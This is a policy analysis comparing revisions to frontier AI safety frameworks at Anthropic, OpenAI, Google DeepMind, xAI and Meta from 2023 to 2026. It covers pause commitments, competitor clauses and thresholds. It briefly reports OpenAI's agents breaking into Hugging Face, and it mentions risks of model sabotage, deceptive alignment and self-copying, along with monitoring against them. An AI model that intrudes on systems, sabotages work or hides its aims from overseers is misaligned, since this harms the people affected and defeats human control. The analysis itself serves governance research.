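Eight months before the Seoul summit, Anthropic made a similar promise on its own. Its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop training or releasing models whenever it could not make them safe enough. The promise took effect on 19 September 2023 and ended on 24 February 2026, after about 29 months. Anthropic keeps the old versions of the policy online and logs its changes, so outsiders can trace how the policy changed over that period.

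The table sets out the main change in each of the nine versions up to July 2026.

| Version | Main change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 19 September 2023 | Sets safety levels and a pause commitment | Starting point |
| 2.0, 15 October 2024 | Loosens testing rules and widens the escape clause; adds new reports and a threshold for automated AI research | Mixed, mostly weakening |
| 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Adds a weapons threshold; drops the duty to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
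| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Excludes more insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must withstand | Weakening |
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Drops the pause commitment; adds Risk Reports and a Roadmap | Weakening on pausing, strengthening on disclosure |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Spells out the AI research threshold and the company's freedom to pause | Mostly clarification |
| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | Gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust powers over external review | Strengthening |
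| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Rewrites the threshold for novel weapons | Unclear |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Narrows the AI research threshold and staff access to full reports; requires disclosure of redactions | Mixed |

### The pause commitment and its escape clause

The original policy required Anthropic to apply a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model passed a certain level of capability, for example in biology. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about what such models could do.

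The pause commitment gave these rules their force. In version 1.0, as quoted by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic wrote "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build models outran its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. The wording stayed firm through the next three versions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

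The policy had a competitor clause from the start. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of GovAI, traces how the clause grew. In version 1.0 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor's recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 set a much lower bar. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. If it did lower its safeguards, Anthropic would acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

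This weakened the commitment, because a rival that was merely careless could now release Anthropic from its duty. The change log describes eleven notable changes in version 2.0 but omits the wider escape clause. It describes the company as "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

### Rules that changed as they came due

Version 2.0 also loosened several rules on testing. Version 1.0 had required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and operate on its own. Version 2.0 made this ability a "checkpoint" that leads only to more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic also dropped a rule that its tests should leave room for a sixfold increase in the scale of training before a model reached a dangerous level.

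On the same day, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer. Some of its other tests had skipped basic techniques for drawing out a model's full capabilities. The company judged that these shortfalls posed minimal risk and argued that nobody could yet predict the right buffer with confidence. That argument may well be right, but Anthropic still removed a requirement it had failed to meet. Version 2.0 also added requirements, such as written reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards, and a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

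Anthropic described version 2.1 as minor, clarifying updates. One of them dropped the company's commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had cited this commitment when he defended the policy against a critic, in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces. Anthropic dropped it on 31 March 2025 and activated its ASL-3 safeguards that May, so it would otherwise have had to define ASL-4 tests within about two months. The company had done part of this work, since version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes and gave more detail on the safeguards for automated AI research.

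The gap was even shorter for version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, within 17 days of Anthropic activating its ASL-3 safeguards. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered model theft by sophisticated insiders. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the work on version 3.0, recalls that staff disagreed about whether the standard required stopping even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model. He considers that unrealistic in the time available. Version 2.2 adopted the less demanding interpretation.

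In early February 2026, the policy required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" on the risks of misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February the company announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold two weeks later. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model, as it had separately promised, so the public got much of the relevant analysis.

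In eleven months, Anthropic removed or narrowed three duties as they came due or seemed about to, so none of them applied in its earlier form when it was needed. This doesn't prove bad faith, especially since work on version 3.0 had begun a year before its release.

### What version 3.0 put in place of the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists four kinds of dangerous capability: helping to make known chemical or biological weapons, helping to make novel ones, sabotage by an AI system with access to sensitive assets, and automated research. For each, it sets out the company's own plan and, separately, the safeguards that would keep the risk low if every developer adopted them.

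Anthropic's own plans are close to its recommendations for developers on known weapons, where it expects to meet the recommendation. They differ most on automated research, the most dangerous case. There, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even a hostile state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the developer's own chief executive could not misuse it either. This would probably require security at about Level 4 on a five-level scale from the research institute RAND. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, log all critical development work, examine its models for bad behaviour, test its defences and report on the results. It says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of AI this advanced.

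An appendix sets out what remains of the pause commitment. Two of its three scenarios involve a "highly capable" model, which version 3.0 defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

- **Anthropic in the lead.** If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release until it has one, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
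- **Careful competitors.** If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and will delay if necessary.
- **A better safeguard elsewhere.** If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it. It does not promise a delay.

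Mowshowitz points out in a second post under the same title that the list omits the most likely case, in which Anthropic has no clear lead and at least one strong competitor is less careful. In that case, the policy requires paperwork and approvals but no delay. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by the risks that other companies are already creating, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe its efforts to obtain regulation. Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

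Williams and Freund describe the change as a reversal of the baseline. The old policy started from strong safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if competitors did not have similar ones. The new policy starts from weaker safeguards, and Anthropic adopts stronger ones if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. The old escape clause required another developer to reach a dangerous level first, whereas Anthropic may now be the first to reach it.

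In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic refers to "more realistic unilateral commitments" and never mentions a pause. It is more direct in the policy's introduction, where it explains that the previous version had required safeguards regardless of what other developers did.

The new duties mostly concern disclosure. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months on all its public models and its riskiest internal ones, with an overall judgement of whether the benefits justify the risks. It must also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. The company says it will "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious just because it can't meet them. It also keeps an archive of goals it has completed or substantially changed, so outsiders can check for such changes.

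The policy requires an independent review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted it so heavily that the public can't properly judge its conclusions. Anthropic has gone further than this in practice, and was already running trial reviews in February 2026. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methods of a Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low.

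### How Anthropic can change the policy

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose any change. The board must consult the Trust before approving it. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record the differences in the change log.

The rule was the same in versions 3.0 and 3.4. The duty to record differences produced little detail for version 3.0, where it mattered most. In the log, Anthropic calls that version a "comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers to the announcement for a summary. Its list of versions offers marked-up comparisons for 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite might have been unreadable, but Anthropic could have included a sentence on the pause commitment in the log.

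### Four revisions in five months

The most important changes Anthropic made between April and July 2026 were to the thresholds, because the thresholds determine when the other duties apply.

Versions 3.1 and 3.4 both changed the definition of automated research. Version 3.1 clarified that the pace of AI progress had to double, and that doubling researchers' productivity was not enough. By version 3.4, a model crossed the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also crossed the threshold if progress reached twice the fastest sustained pace the company had seen without much help from AI, and automation was a plausible cause.

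Version 3.4 also excluded from the threshold any case in which AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other obstacles grow at the same time and keep the overall pace of progress level. Anthropic excluded this case because it would not expect the pace to keep accelerating. The February wording could have covered it, so the new text probably requires less of Anthropic. The company acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

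The change to the threshold for novel weapons in version 3.3 is harder to class. Under the February text, a model crossed the threshold if it significantly helped a moderately resourced team cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Version 3.3 lowers the required damage to a level comparable to COVID-19 or worse. But it also requires more than significant help, because the model must be able to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Whether the threshold now covers more models or fewer depends on which change has the larger effect.

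Some of the smaller changes reduce what the company has to do. In February, "separate internal reviewers" had to comment on each Risk Report, but by July Anthropic only had to seek comprehensive internal feedback. The change log suggests that Anthropic made this change in version 3.1, which it described as mostly clarification. Since version 3.4, Anthropic can also leave out of a Risk Report any model it released in the 30 days before publication. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on how the policy had changed since the previous report, so readers at least learn about the revisions.

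### Karnofsky's case for revision

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He began pushing for the change the following month and has taken significant responsibility for it. He considers the new policy better for safety, whatever happens to regulation, and bases his argument on three problems with the old one.

Staff generally understood ASL-4 and ASL-5 to require protection against state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the capabilities requiring that protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such defences in that time without halting development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost as much. He also said the goals were too remote to motivate anyone. ASL-3, which was hard but achievable, had led the company to build much better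 defences against misuse.

The announcement supports Karnofsky by citing RAND's judgement that Security Level 5 is "currently not possible". That judgement concerns the top level of the scale, but Anthropic also turned Level 4 from a commitment into a recommendation. The case for that change depends on Karnofsky's own estimate of what the company could build in time. He is well placed to make that estimate, but outsiders can't check it.

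If Anthropic had declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have had to stop work. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models were below those thresholds or that its safeguards were adequate. He doesn't think the pressure led the company to make any unreasonable judgements, but he expected it to grow. Williams and Freund accept that the old policy created an incentive to reach these conclusions.

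This is probably his best argument, since a rule that penalizes honest measurement will tend to produce bad measurements. Version 3.0 reduces the pressure but doesn't remove it, because Anthropic still decides whether a model has crossed the threshold for automated research, and crossing it can still trigger external review and, in two scenarios, a delay. Another remedy would have been to let an independent body make that decision.

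Karnofsky believes that some competitors would treat a pause by Anthropic alone as an opportunity. He also doubts that it would alarm governments, because there may be a long period, which he calls a "grey zone", when a company can show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would have looked alarmist if it had paused instead of activating the safeguards.

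Nobody can test this directly, because Anthropic never paused under the old policy, but its conduct since then suggests that a delay need not be ruinous. In November 2026 it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, Mathur reported. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also describes a pause in general releases. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. It is debatable whether this delay is long enough, but it was voluntary, and Karnofsky had always argued that the company should be free to pause without being required to.

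He also explains why Anthropic didn't keep the old text and invoke the escape clause when needed. He feared this would teach other companies that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient, and he thought staff could not work towards two incompatible sets of goals.

### The people who relied on the promise

Mowshowitz agrees with part of this. He thinks Anthropic was right to admit in advance that it would not keep the promise, and he thanks the company for doing so. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, calls the old policy "obviously unworkable". But both complain that Anthropic benefited from a promise it then broke.

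Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that it was ready to pause if it could not defend its models against state-backed hackers. Hubinger told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that anyone who doubted this hadn't read the policy. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh says the company used the commitments to recruit people who cared about safety and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to strict regulation.

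Anthropic's defenders reply that the policy always allowed revision. Karnofsky says the company is responsible for giving the impression that the policy was a binding promise, though he never saw it that way himself. Hubinger maintains that he meant only that the policy stated clearly where the limits were, not that they would never move. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, denies that it made "any kind of U-turn".

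Drake Thomas, another employee, prefers the new policy but writes that the company and many of its staff, himself included, made the commitments sound far more "ironclad" in 2023 and 2024 than they turned out to be. He considers this poor judgement that deserves criticism. He accepts that the policy played some part in recruitment, but doubts that it made regulation less likely.

These admissions make it hard to dismiss the complaint as a misreading. Karnofsky explains why keeping the promise might have been a mistake, but that doesn't settle whether people had reason to rely on it. A treaty's notice period gives those who relied on the treaty time to adjust. People outside Anthropic had no such warning, although Thomas says that drafts close to version 3.0 had circulated widely within the company for at least three months.

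The revision also gives outsiders less reason to rely on the company's next promise. Mowshowitz now reads the whole policy as a statement of intent, because Anthropic has shown that it will rewrite a central commitment when it thinks that best. In October 2026 the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed version 3.0 among the reasons to doubt the company. Dario Amodei answered with a list of costly steps Anthropic had taken for safety, including strict filtering of biological content and a delay to its Mythos model. His answer is relevant to how Anthropic behaves, but it doesn't restore confidence in the company's written commitments.

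### GovAI's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund, who stress that they write for themselves and not for GovAI, first reacted badly to version 3.0 but came to view it more favorably. They compare three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused when necessary, which would have put it behind its competitors. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk its own models added. They prefer the third option, which was to drop the promise, explain why and offer something in return.

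They still think that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, such a release would have caused a scandal and perhaps drawn in regulators. It will attract less attention if Anthropic admits the high risk in a Risk Report and justifies the release anyway. Chris Painter of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, raised a related concern that without a fixed threshold that halts development, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

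Williams and Freund worry less than others partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. This is a weak defence of the new policy but useful evidence about the old one. If well-informed readers already discounted the promise to pause, it may have affected conduct less than its wording suggested.

They also suggest commitments that the company could have made without worrying about its competitors, such as minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or a requirement that the board approve the release of any model above a certain capability. They add that if Anthropic believes only collective action can keep the risk low, it should campaign harder for regulation. Their final judgement depends on how Anthropic carries out the policy and whether other companies copy the loosening without adopting the new reports.

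### What survived and what grew stronger

Anthropic has kept its ASL-3 protections through every revision of the policy since activating them. They include classifiers that screen prompts and answers for dangerous content, controls on who may bypass those classifiers, payments to outsiders who find weaknesses, and measures against model theft. Version 3.4 commits the company to keep protections at least as strong as these, whatever its competitors do. Williams and Freund confirm that version 3.0 did not lower any safeguard already in place.

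Karnofsky is confident that Anthropic would not have built such strong defences against misuse without a policy very like the original. The work involved many teams with other priorities, and a public goal gave them a reason to cooperate. He is an insider with a stake in the policy's reputation, but he is also its leading internal critic, so his view deserves some weight. If he is right, the original policy changed the company's conduct most where its demands were achievable, and Anthropic kept those demands.

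Several accountability measures also remain. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, a third party checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, and the company may not use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns. In February 2026 it added more ways for staff to report violations and a way to ask about them informally.

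The clearest gain since then is that the Long-Term Benefit Trust has more power. Version 3.0 required Anthropic only to consult the Trust when choosing external reviewers. Since version 3.2, Anthropic has needed the Trust's approval for that choice, and the Trust can demand an external review of a Risk Report even when the policy would not otherwise require one. The Trust also receives regular briefings on training, test results and safeguards. However, the board still only has to consult the Trust on changes to the policy itself, so the Trust could not have blocked the removal of the pause commitment.

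## Framework revisions at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta have all replaced or revised their first safety frameworks. Most of the changes are smaller than Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment, and they are easy to miss without comparing the old and new texts. Several changes make a company's safeguards depend on what its competitors do.

### OpenAI's shorter list of risks

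OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023 and called it "a living document". Its main rule, as summarised in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, limited the deployment or development of a model based on its level of risk. The framework covered risks including persuasion, nuclear and radiological weapons, and "model autonomy".

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, tracks only three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has a High threshold, at which OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model, and a Critical threshold, at which it also needs them during development.

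OpenAI adopted five criteria for deciding which risks to track. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks because it did not fit the criteria, and said it would address it through its product rules and misuse investigations. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk.

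OpenAI's explanation for this change was incomplete. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that the company did not say why the excluded risks fail the criteria. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agrees that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but does not think this excuses OpenAI. He points out that the old Critical threshold described a model that could "convince almost anyone to take action". Such a model seems capable of causing severe harm, so OpenAI's case probably depends on whether anyone can measure the risk or remedy the damage.

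OpenAI moved other risks to a new list of "Research Categories", which it promises to study but for which it sets no High or Critical thresholds. One is a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, for which OpenAI considered its threat models too immature. If a model gains this ability, the suggested response is to move the risk back to the tracked list. OpenAI also put nuclear and radiological weapons on the research list because it could not fully study them without access to classified information. These are sensible reasons for uncertainty, but the moves still weaken the framework because they replace thresholds with research.

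The Beta also included a dedicated workstream to look for new categories of risk. In the 2025 version, OpenAI promises only to review the tracked categories periodically or when it learns something significant.

Some parts of OpenAI's framework became stricter. For example, a model with High hacking ability now needs safeguards against its own misaligned behaviour before OpenAI can use it widely inside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, describes this as much better than the old text, which had one sentence on alignment. But the post also says that the new version does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment".

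Thirteen months later, on 28 May 2026, OpenAI restored manipulation to its published policies in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company released it to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. The framework includes a risk tier for harmful manipulation and another for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

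### OpenAI's competitor clause

The April 2025 version also added a competitor clause. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards against that kind of risk. OpenAI reasons that such a release could make the world more dangerous and limit how much its own safeguards can help. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and can then lower its safeguards only if:

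- it judges that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support this claim.

OpenAI's clause requires it to remain safer than the competitor, which Anthropic's clause at the time did not. This requirement would be easy to meet if the competitor were very careless.

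OpenAI may find it difficult to confirm what a competitor has done. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the company said in an essay of 30 November 2026 that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. If so, OpenAI could rarely use the clause as written.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and this part of the framework doesn't require the same proof. More dangerous models from competitors could therefore influence an ordinary release decision. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it doesn't have to announce that it has lowered its standards because of a competitor.

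### Astra and the promised rewrite

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model that reaches a Critical threshold until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not specified any such safeguards when it published the framework, and it expected to update the text before any of its models reached that level.

On 7 August 2026, less than a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI determined that its upcoming model Astra might have Critical hacking ability. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "will evolve" the framework to bring together safeguards across training and deployment. Axios' headline called this a rewrite (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed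 that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It still linked to the announcement of the framework's April 2025 version, so the update that OpenAI had expected to make first had evidently not appeared.

It is less clear whether OpenAI met its duty to halt. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for deployment, and it postponed its largest planned training run. On 18 August many Astra workloads were still on hold, but some training and evaluation of the model continued under the company's strictest security rules. OpenAI could argue that those rules were the safeguards it had to specify, or that it had not yet established that Astra was Critical. A critic could reply that OpenAI wrote the rules during development and then judged for itself whether they were good enough. The 2025 text does not rule out that practice.

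OpenAI has tightened its practices. Before August, it did not monitor every training run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it covers.

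These requirements appeared in a company post, not in a new version of the framework. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, explains the company's safeguards from research to public release. OpenAI appears not to have replaced the 2025 framework by the end of that month. Its practices therefore became stricter before its formal policy did, which makes it harder for outsiders to notice if the company later relaxes them.

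### Google DeepMind's four versions

Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* lists four versions of the company's framework: 1.0 in May 2024, 2.0 in February 2025, 3.0 in September 2025 and 3.1 in April 2026. The framework is built around Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. Version 1.0 had levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* describes an approach to misuse and to deceptive alignment, the risk that a model might hide its aims from its overseers.

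*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* has the most detailed comparison of versions 2.0 and 3.0. Google DeepMind and xAI changed their frameworks while Stelling and her colleagues were scoring them, so the team could compare the old and new texts using the same criteria. One researcher initially scored three of the study's four dimensions, another scored governance, and two more checked the scores for consistency. The study scores firm wording higher than discretionary wording, so a change from "will" to "may" lowers a company's score even if its practices stay the same.

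Stelling and colleagues found that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework was weaker in several ways. The threshold for AI research had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of dangerous acceleration, but version 3.0 referred only to "historical rates". Two hacking thresholds, which had numerical benchmarks, became one. Version 2.0 had named three internal councils that might review safety decisions, but version 3.0 mentioned only an "appropriate governance function". Google DeepMind also removed a list of the evidence it would use to monitor released models, and no longer promised to update its safety cases.

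The study also found that version 3.0 allowed the company to justify releasing a model by comparing the risk it added with the risk from competitors' models. It found no such provision in version 2.0. This finding covers only release decisions, so version 2.0 may still have tied other measures, such as security, to what the rest of the industry did. The study criticised version 3.0 for promising to balance safety with innovation without specifying how.

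In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) described the revision differently, saying that it had "sharpened" its capability levels to identify the threats that needed the strictest treatment and had given more detail about how it assessed risk. Both accounts could be right, because a definition may focus on the worst threats and still be harder for an outsider to test. Version 3.0 also covered harmful manipulation, which was not a domain in version 1.0.

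*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* is mostly stricter than the previous version and identifies two main changes. The company added Tracked Capability Levels, which require it to assess and reduce risks that are significant but not yet critical. It also raised its security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

The contents list in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also includes a section on governance and accountability, which the list in version 3.0 lacks. The company therefore at least returned to the subject seven months after it removed the names of its councils.

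### xAI's draft and its replacement

xAI published its first framework as a draft, dated 10 February 2025. xAI (2025) expected it to apply only to future models that were not yet in development, and planned to release an updated version within three months. A copy xAI dated 20 February makes the same statements. The finished version did not appear until 20 August, six months after the draft.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, also on AI Lab Watch, identifies the loss of the draft's evaluation thresholds as the biggest difference between xAI's draft and its August framework. The August text still mentions optional thresholds, but it omits the draft's thresholds for dangerous capabilities. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, which xAI released in July, about a month before the change, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. This did not breach a rule in force, because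 xAI had never put the draft into effect, but the timing makes it more important to know why the company changed the text.

xAI also weakened other statements. The February draft promised that outside experts would test its safeguards, but the August version says only that the company "may" give vetted experts unredacted versions of its publications. The draft committed xAI to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, and this too became something it "may" do. On the other hand, the August framework had relatively strong protections for whistleblowers, and AI Lab Watch welcomed its plan to assess how xAI uses AI internally.

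On 31 December 2025, xAI replaced this document with the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, which sorts model behaviour into vulnerability to abuse, worrying tendencies such as deceiving users, and capabilities that people could use for good or harm. The 30 June 2026 version keeps these groups and uses terms from the European Union's code of practice for AI (xAI, 2026). That summer, the Future of Life Institute gave xAI a failing grade and moved it from fourth to seventh place in its safety index, although the index covers much more than a company's framework.

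The xAI case shows why Stelling and colleagues want companies to explain each change. xAI may have found that its draft thresholds measured the wrong thing, or it may have removed them because Grok 4 had crossed them, and the two texts don't show which. OpenAI's account of why it dropped persuasion is incomplete, but critics can check it against the company's own criteria. Explanations help outsiders test a company's reasoning, but they can be self-serving and don't prove its motives.

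### Meta's move to closed models

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of early 2025 included a competitor test in its main threshold. Stelling and colleagues report that the threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, such as an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network. If a competitor's model could already enable the same scenario, Meta could argue that its own model did not meet the threshold. Meta therefore had less need for a separate competitor clause. The framework was stronger in other respects, and Meta scored highest of the twelve companies for modelling how harm might occur.

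In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark. *Life After Llama* reports that the model is proprietary, unlike the earlier Llama models, whose weights anyone could download. Meta assessed it under an "updated Advanced AI Scaling Framework", which sets out threat models, tests and thresholds for release. The company tested Muse Spark before and after adding safeguards, and the tests covered alignment as well as dangerous capabilities.

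Assessments of Meta's direction differ. In July 2026, outside reviewers counted it among the companies that had retreated from their pause commitments. The same month, the Future of Life Institute moved Meta up from sixth to fourth place in its index. Meta may have published more even as it weakened its commitments. Its change from Llama's downloadable weights to the closed Muse Spark also complicates the comparison, because Meta can monitor or withdraw a closed model but can't recall downloaded weights. A rule that would be too loose for Llama might therefore be adequate for Muse Spark.

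### Whether companies copied one another

The table lists the main changes chronologically. It includes OpenAI's new practices from August 2026, although they are not part of its framework.

| Company | Date | Clause | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Persuasion | Removed from tracked risks (weaker) | Does not fit the criteria for severe harm |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Nuclear weapons and self-copying | Moved to research list (weaker) | Classified information; immature threat models |
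| OpenAI | April 2025 | Competitors | May lower safeguards under set conditions (weaker) | A competitor's release may limit what OpenAI's safeguards can achieve |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Misalignment | Safeguards required for some internal use (stronger) | Models are becoming more capable and autonomous |
| xAI | August 2025 | Capability thresholds | Draft thresholds removed (weaker) | No clear reason, according to the study |
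| xAI | August 2025 | Outside testing and notifying police | Firm promises became optional (weaker) | No clear reason, according to the study |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Capability levels | Less precise definitions (weaker) | To focus on the most critical threats |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Competitors | May compare added risk with competitors' (weaker) | No clear reason, according to the study |
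| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | Early tracking and security | New levels and a higher security standard (stronger) | To act earlier and protect against more kinds of attacker |
| Meta | By April 2026 | Whole framework | New framework applied to Muse Spark (unclear) | Unclear |
| OpenAI | May 2026 | Manipulation | Included in a separate legal framework (stronger) | To align with new laws |
| OpenAI | August 2026 | Monitoring and isolation | Wider monitoring and tighter security (stronger) | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities |

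Companies borrow from one another's frameworks. In the footnotes to its 2025 framework, OpenAI says that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework partly informed OpenAI's five criteria for tracking risks. The reports strengthened OpenAI's framework, but OpenAI then used the criteria to justify removing persuasion from the risks it tracks. This is the clearest written link between one company's framework and the weakening of another's, although Meta had not loosened anything by publishing its own criteria.

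The evidence for copying is weaker for competitor clauses. Anthropic widened its clause in October 2024, OpenAI added one in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added its provision that September. OpenAI knew of Anthropic's updated policy, since it credits that version for the reports, but it doesn't credit Anthropic for the competitor clause and chose different conditions.

The companies also shared a reason to add such clauses, the fear of losing ground to less careful competitors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI consults on risk, warned in 2025 that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a company if its competitors had weaker safeguards. The order in which the companies added the clauses is as consistent with this shared concern as it is with imitation.

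New laws can also lead companies to make similar changes at about the same time. Anthropic published a compliance framework and xAI issued its renamed framework in December 2025, and OpenAI published its own legal document in May 2026. OpenAI cites the laws as its reason, so it was not necessarily copying Anthropic.

There is little sign that other companies copied Anthropic when it dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. The next version of Google DeepMind's framework, released less than two months later, was stricter. In May, OpenAI reaffirmed its framework, including the duty to halt at a Critical threshold. It later paused some of its work, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. xAI's framework had no such commitment to drop. Meta is the most plausible case of copying, but it was using its updated framework only six weeks after Anthropic's announcement, which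 left little time to respond. Persuasion policies also count against a general pattern of copying, because Google DeepMind's framework covered harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI had dropped the subject.

Competitor clauses can spread weaker safeguards even if no company revises its framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that when companies measure risk against one another, one company's lower standards change the baseline for the rest. OpenAI would have to announce any change it made under its clause, but under Meta's 2025 threshold, a competitor's release could have narrowed Meta's duties without an announcement or a change to the text.

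## The White House Accord and other company pledges of 2026

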